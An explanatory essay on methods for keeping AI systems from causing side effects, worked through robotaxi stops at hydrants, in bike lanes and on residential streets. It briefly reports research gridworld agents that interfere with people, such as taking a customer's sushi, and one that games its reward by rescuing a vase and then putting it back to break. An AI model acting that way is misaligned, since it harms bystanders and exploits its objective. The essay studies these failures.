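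With 1,000 cars and two roads, slack has the same effect on traffic as a toll. If every app accepts a trip up to seven minutes longer to avoid the street, drivers stay on the main road once 300 cars are on the street, because taking it would then save them seven minutes or less. But the method doesn't supply the seven-minute figure, which came from adding up the delay to other drivers and the harm to residents.

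### Which objective comes first

In their earlier survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that putting the task first is unsuitable when the harm is safety-critical. This is a serious problem in the hydrant example, where stopping can lead to a death.

A designer can reverse the order, so that the car minimizes harm first and uses service only to choose among equally harmless places. The loading zone would then rank first at any distance within the search area, as with the ranked groups in Waymo's grading patent. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms for ranked objectives, proves that they settle on the right behavior and uses them to impose safety constraints.

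The reversed order, like a flat ban, suits bike lanes less well than hydrants. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a theoretical study of ranked objectives, concludes that ranking is appropriate only where the objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon. It suggests a safety guardrail as one possible first objective. Keeping hydrants clear seems to fit, while stopping in a bike lane is closer to an ordinary trade-off. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) makes the ranking depend on context. For example, a car could put keeping the bike lane clear ahead of shortening the passenger's walk only at rush hour.

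### Learning from feedback which actions do harm

A ranking is no help if the system doesn't know which actions are harmful. In the puddle test, the car started with no such knowledge and learned a penalty from feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds:

- A person gives the exact penalty for situations picked at random.
- A person approves or disapproves of actions. A strict judge rejects every harmful action, and a lenient one rejects only severe harm.
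- A person watches the car and corrects it.
- A person demonstrates the task, and the car treats any action of its own that differs as harmful.
- The car tries out actions and receives penalties, preferably in a simulator.

A statistical model estimated the penalty in situations that the feedback didn't cover. Corrections required the least feedback. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced the harm substantially after 500 questions. Demonstrations were less reliable, because they gave no information about situations the demonstrator never entered.

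The kind of feedback could decide where a taxi stops. If a strict judge rejects both the hydrant and the bike lane, the car gives them the same penalty, because a rejection doesn't show how bad an action is. The method breaks ties in favor of the task, so with a slack of 0.10 the car stops at the hydrant. If a lenient judge rejected only the hydrant, the car would stop in the bike lane instead. It would stay there even with a slack of 0.48, because the bike lane and the loading zone would both have a penalty of zero.

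It matters even more who gives the feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the penalty depend on what the "user" will tolerate. That works for a robot that dirties a rug, if the user owns the rug. But a robotaxi's user is the passenger, and a car that gets feedback only from passengers could learn that blocking a hydrant or a bike lane is harmless.

Cyclists would reject stopping in the bike lane and firefighters would reject stopping at the hydrant before any harm occurred, whereas learning from accidents might require millions of stops. But people who aren't on the trip have no reason to care how far the passenger walks. The residents of every residential street might reject all through traffic. If they did, each street would get the same penalty, and an app choosing between two of them would again recommend the faster one. Feedback about severity, such as how many cars an hour are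 tolerable, would be more useful than a yes or no.

Feedback also can't teach the car about something the car doesn't represent. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed puddles and pedestrians from the information available to the simulated car, it became much worse at avoiding splashes, however much feedback it got. A taxi whose map lacks a hydrant would have the same problem. It would interpret a firefighter's rejection as an objection to an ordinary piece of curb, and might learn to avoid similar curbs or disregard the rejection as noise.

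Experts have limited time, so it makes sense to ask them only about doubtful cases. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that picks which situations to ask about and what type of feedback to request, weighing what the system would learn against the effort of asking. A company could ask firefighters about a few unusual hydrants and, for bike lanes, rely on information that is easier to collect, such as complaints.

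### Changing the street instead of the software

Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose a remedy that leaves the objective alone. A person looks at what the system does and makes small changes to its surroundings, choosing the change with the greatest value of

reduction in harm − cost of the change.

They call this environment shaping. A change must not stop the system from doing its task or make the task much more costly.

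On the invented block, the city could move the loading zone closer to the door. With the original weights, the loading zone scores 0.42 plus half its closeness, so it beats the hydrant's 0.80 once its closeness rises above 0.76. The car would then choose the legal space without any new software. Speed humps on a residential street are another form of environment shaping. However, the city pays for these changes, and the method requires control of the surroundings, while a robotaxi company doesn't control the curb.

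### Penalizing change in general

An impact penalty is a general charge in the objective for changing the world more than the task requires, and it needs no list of harms. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the system's total reward as

r − β × d(current state, baseline state).

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty on d. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes such a penalty as a coarse approximation of the part of the objective that covers what the system should leave undisturbed.

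If the baseline is the state of the world when the system started, the system has an incentive to prevent changes that people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a robot in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the system had never acted. In a second gridworld, a robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the end of a belt. With this baseline, the robot rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. To avoid both problems, Krakovna and colleagues recommend stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment only. This idea comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. (Krakovna and colleagues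 revised their 2018 paper to include it.)

The designer must also choose how to measure the distance d. A simple measure is whether the system could still return to the baseline, but it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead counts how many states of the world have become harder to reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

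R(x, s) is 1 if x and s are the same state, and gets smaller the more steps the system needs to get from x to s. Without time discounting, R is the probability of ever reaching s from x. In a gridworld where a robot had to push a box out of its way, this measure led the robot to take a slightly longer route rather than wedge the box permanently in a corner.

Attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues' method, asks how much an action changes the system's ability to pursue other goals:

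penalty = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|.

Qᵢ is the most reward the system could collect for goal i after the action. The method scales the penalty, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from the reward for the task. In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested it in five gridworlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. The system behaved well in all five when it used a model to look nine steps ahead, whereas a system without any penalty caused harm in three. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough for the system to behave well. This is surprising because none of the goals referred to the harm. It suggests that the ability to do one thing tends to go along with the ability to do many others.

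Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a reward rather than a penalty. The system gets a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out tasks that someone might give it later:

bonus = β × sum over tasks i of F(i) × min(Vᵢ(current), Vᵢ(baseline)).

F(i) is the probability of task i, and V is smaller the longer the task would take. This version assumes that actions have predictable results. Because it takes the smaller value, the system gains nothing by saving the sushi for a future task. In the hardest gridworld, with three coins to collect and three boxes in the way, a robot without the bonus left all three boxes stuck. An approximate version of the bonus reduced the number of stuck boxes to about one, and the exact version needed more memory than the computer had.

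### Why an impact penalty barely notices the hydrant

These measures concern the system's own options, but in these cases firefighters and residents are the ones who lose options. A car that stops at a hydrant can drive away a minute later and still reach every street and serve every passenger, so each measure gives the stop about the same small penalty as a stop in the loading zone. Driving down a residential street also leaves the car able to do everything it could do before.

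The designer could add fires to the model. Suppose that one hydrant stop in a million coincides with a fire, that the building then burns down because of the delay, and that the building is still standing in half of all the model's states. The stop then reduces average reachability by 0.5 × 0.000001. To offset the hydrant's advantage of 0.48 in service over the loading zone, β would have to be 960,000. At that weight, any action certain to put even one state in a million out of reach would incur a penalty of 0.96, which is more than the whole value of the trip, so the car might stay at the depot to avoid wearing down a tire.

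Choosing a baseline is also difficult, because "doing nothing" is hard to define for a car. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car is no worse than that crash, so it isn't penalized. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but this is specific to driving.

If doing nothing means standing still, a robotaxi waiting for help in a traffic lane has an impact of zero. The cars that blocked fire crews during the San Francisco blackout would have received no penalty for staying where they were, and neither would a car already parked at a hydrant. Designers can use forecasts to penalize the whole stop when the car pulls in, but the car then has no reason to leave if a siren sounds, because the penalty has already been applied.

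Krakovna and colleagues showed the same weakness in 2020 with an example about a door. A robot opens the door to go to the store, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes it again. Under stepwise inaction, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. They therefore recommend comparing with a world where the robot did nothing from the beginning. For a taxi, this would mean comparing the street with one where the car never left the depot. A car at a hydrant would then still gain by moving, provided the measure counted what the fire crew can do.

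Impact penalties are better suited to permanent harm that the car can predict, such as injuring a pedestrian. They can't help when the car has lost track of the pedestrian.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the difficulty of setting the weight on the penalty. In Turner and colleagues' method, the designer fixes this weight, λ, in advance. The newer method adjusts it while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes, even with finite data. This could work well for parking tickets or blocked bike lanes. It would do little for the hydrant if the company recorded a bad outcome only when a fire got worse, since that rate would be close to zero at any weight. The company would have to record every hydrant stop as a bad outcome, so it would already have to know that hydrants matter.

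### Counting what other people want to do

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, fill the gap more directly by including other people's prospects in the system's reward. ("Agents" is their word for everyone who acts, whether human or machine.) When several agents act at once, the reward is

α₁ × own reward + sum over other agents i of αᵢ × expected reward of agent i.

Each α is a caring coefficient. If every coefficient except the system's own is zero, the system is selfish. The expected reward averages over what agent i might want, since the system may not know.

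In their main example, two agents each need the only key to a factory to build a box. The first agent learns how to behave, and the second follows a fixed routine. The results depend on how much weight the first agent gives the second, with its own weight at 1:

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
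| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key loses the first agent one point and saves the second 90, so a weight just above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough. Keeping the key is like blocking a hydrant, in that it does no lasting damage but stops someone else from doing their job in the meantime.

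The earlier invented figures for harm make it possible to try this on the block. A hydrant stop and a bike-lane stop each do an average of 0.05 units of harm, the first to people in a fire and the second to cyclists. If the same coefficient α applies to both groups, the places score:

- Hydrant: 0.70 − 0.05α
- Bike lane: 0.65 − 0.05α
- Loading zone: 0.22

The car moves to the loading zone when α exceeds 9.6. Raising the weight on legality made the car move to the bike lane first, but raising α does not, because the formula counts the harm in both places on the same scale. This result depends on the estimate of 0.05 for the hydrant, which requires knowing how often fires happen near hydrants and how much a delay matters.

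Alamdari and colleagues also offer a worst-case version, in which the system maximizes the result for whichever possible agent would do worst. If one possible agent is a fire crew that needs this hydrant now, the car will keep clear of the hydrant, however unlikely that need is. But another possible agent is an ambulance that needs the lane beside the loading zone, so the car might find nowhere to stop.

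One of their examples closely resembles cut-through traffic. An agent's garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and the owner loses 20 points each time somebody walks through. A system that gives the owner a weight of 1 goes around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer way. Whether building the fence is considerate depends on how much the third agent's time should count. Similarly, a routing app that gave one street that much weight might favor closing it, even if that slowed other drivers.

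Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how to obtain a realistic account of what other agents want, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Firefighters' needs are fairly easy to model, since they want access to every hydrant at all times. Residents' preferences vary more. Some may object to noise and others only to speeding, and one resident may resent a delivery driver whom another relies on. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to programs that plan with explicit rules, and defines side effects by what other agents can no longer do. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) extends the approach to AI agents that serve people with differing values.

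### What designers have to know in advance

| Method | What designers must supply | Who could supply it for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives with slack | A rating of each harm, the order of the objectives and the permitted loss | The company, or a regulator that sets the slack |
| Learning from feedback | Judges who recognize the harm, and data that distinguishes harmful places from others | Firefighters, cyclists and residents, with an accurate map |
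| Impact penalties | A meaning for "doing nothing", a forecast of its results and a weight | The company's engineers |
| Counting other agents' goals | What the others want, how they behave and how much each counts | Fire departments and surveys, with a political decision about the weights |

Impact penalties require the least knowledge of particular harms but are the worst at detecting the hydrant. In a related 2022 comparison, Saisubramanian and colleagues gave an impact penalty the same learned estimate of harm as their own method. The penalty did badly however much feedback went into the estimate, but with perfect knowledge of the harm it sometimes came close to the best possible result. They had to modify the penalty method to make the comparison, so the result is only moderate evidence against it.

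A designer who knows about hydrants can forbid stopping next to them. The general methods would be most valuable for harms nobody has listed, but in parking and routing each of them depends on someone having thought about who might be affected.

### Harm that takes many cars

All of these methods can also fail in another way if each car calculates its penalty alone. If any one of the 23 Waymos behind the van in San Francisco had been absent, the other 22 would still have blocked the street. A penalty for the difference one car makes would therefore have been close to zero for every car, even though together they caused the obstruction. The same problem arises on a residential street where residents don't mind one more car but do mind 300.

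Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study teams of robots that do no harm individually. Their example is a warehouse where several robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at once and people can't get past. A central monitor estimates the joint harm, H, and divides it among the robots. It first works out how low each robot could have brought the harm by acting differently, Lᵢ, while the others carried on as before. Leaving out a tiny constant, the robot's share is

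bᵢ = ½ × (Hmax + H − Lᵢ), and share = H × bᵢ ÷ (sum of all b),

where Hmax is the greatest harm possible. Each robot then plans again with its share as a penalty, still putting its own task first.

Suppose three robotaxis on a residential street together cause nine units of harm, the maximum possible. Two are taking a shortcut, and either could have reduced the harm to five by using the main road. The third is collecting a resident and had no alternative. The first two each get a penalty of 3.3 and the third gets 2.3, so the formula still assigns about a quarter of the total to the car that had no alternative. None of the 23 cars behind the van could have reduced the harm alone, and the formula gives each an equal share instead of zero.

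Rustagi and Saisubramanian tried this on two small wheeled robots making deliveries, on a map where the robots couldn't avoid harm entirely. The robots were in harmful situations 40 percent of the time without any remedy and 10 percent with the new method. An adapted version of Alamdari and colleagues' considerate reward raised the figure from 40 to 47 percent, because with so few robots the joint penalty was small and each robot became less careful. Two robots are weak evidence about either method, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian made the adaptation themselves. But in simulations with larger teams, their method also did better than the alternatives when only half the robots changed their plans.

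Their formula for the joint harm would need changing before anyone used it on traffic. It assumes that harm grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, because an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor makes little difference. In the formula's simplest form, ten cars on one street would cause ln 11 = 2.4 units of harm, while five on each of two streets would cause 2 × ln 6 = 3.6. A fleet minimizing that total would send all ten down the same street. In congestion, however, each additional car usually delays more people than the last.

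In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues instead have the robots coordinate with each other, using human feedback and a slack on each robot's task. Their method deals with harm that arises among a few robots at a time. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that this kind of coordination becomes unworkable in large systems. Their own central monitor handled 100 simulated robots, taking between four minutes and about three and a half hours depending on the task.

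A robotaxi company could run such a monitor for its own fleet, since it already knows where its cars are. It couldn't assign a share of the harm to a rival's cars or to people driving with a different app, and these make up much of the traffic on most residential streets.
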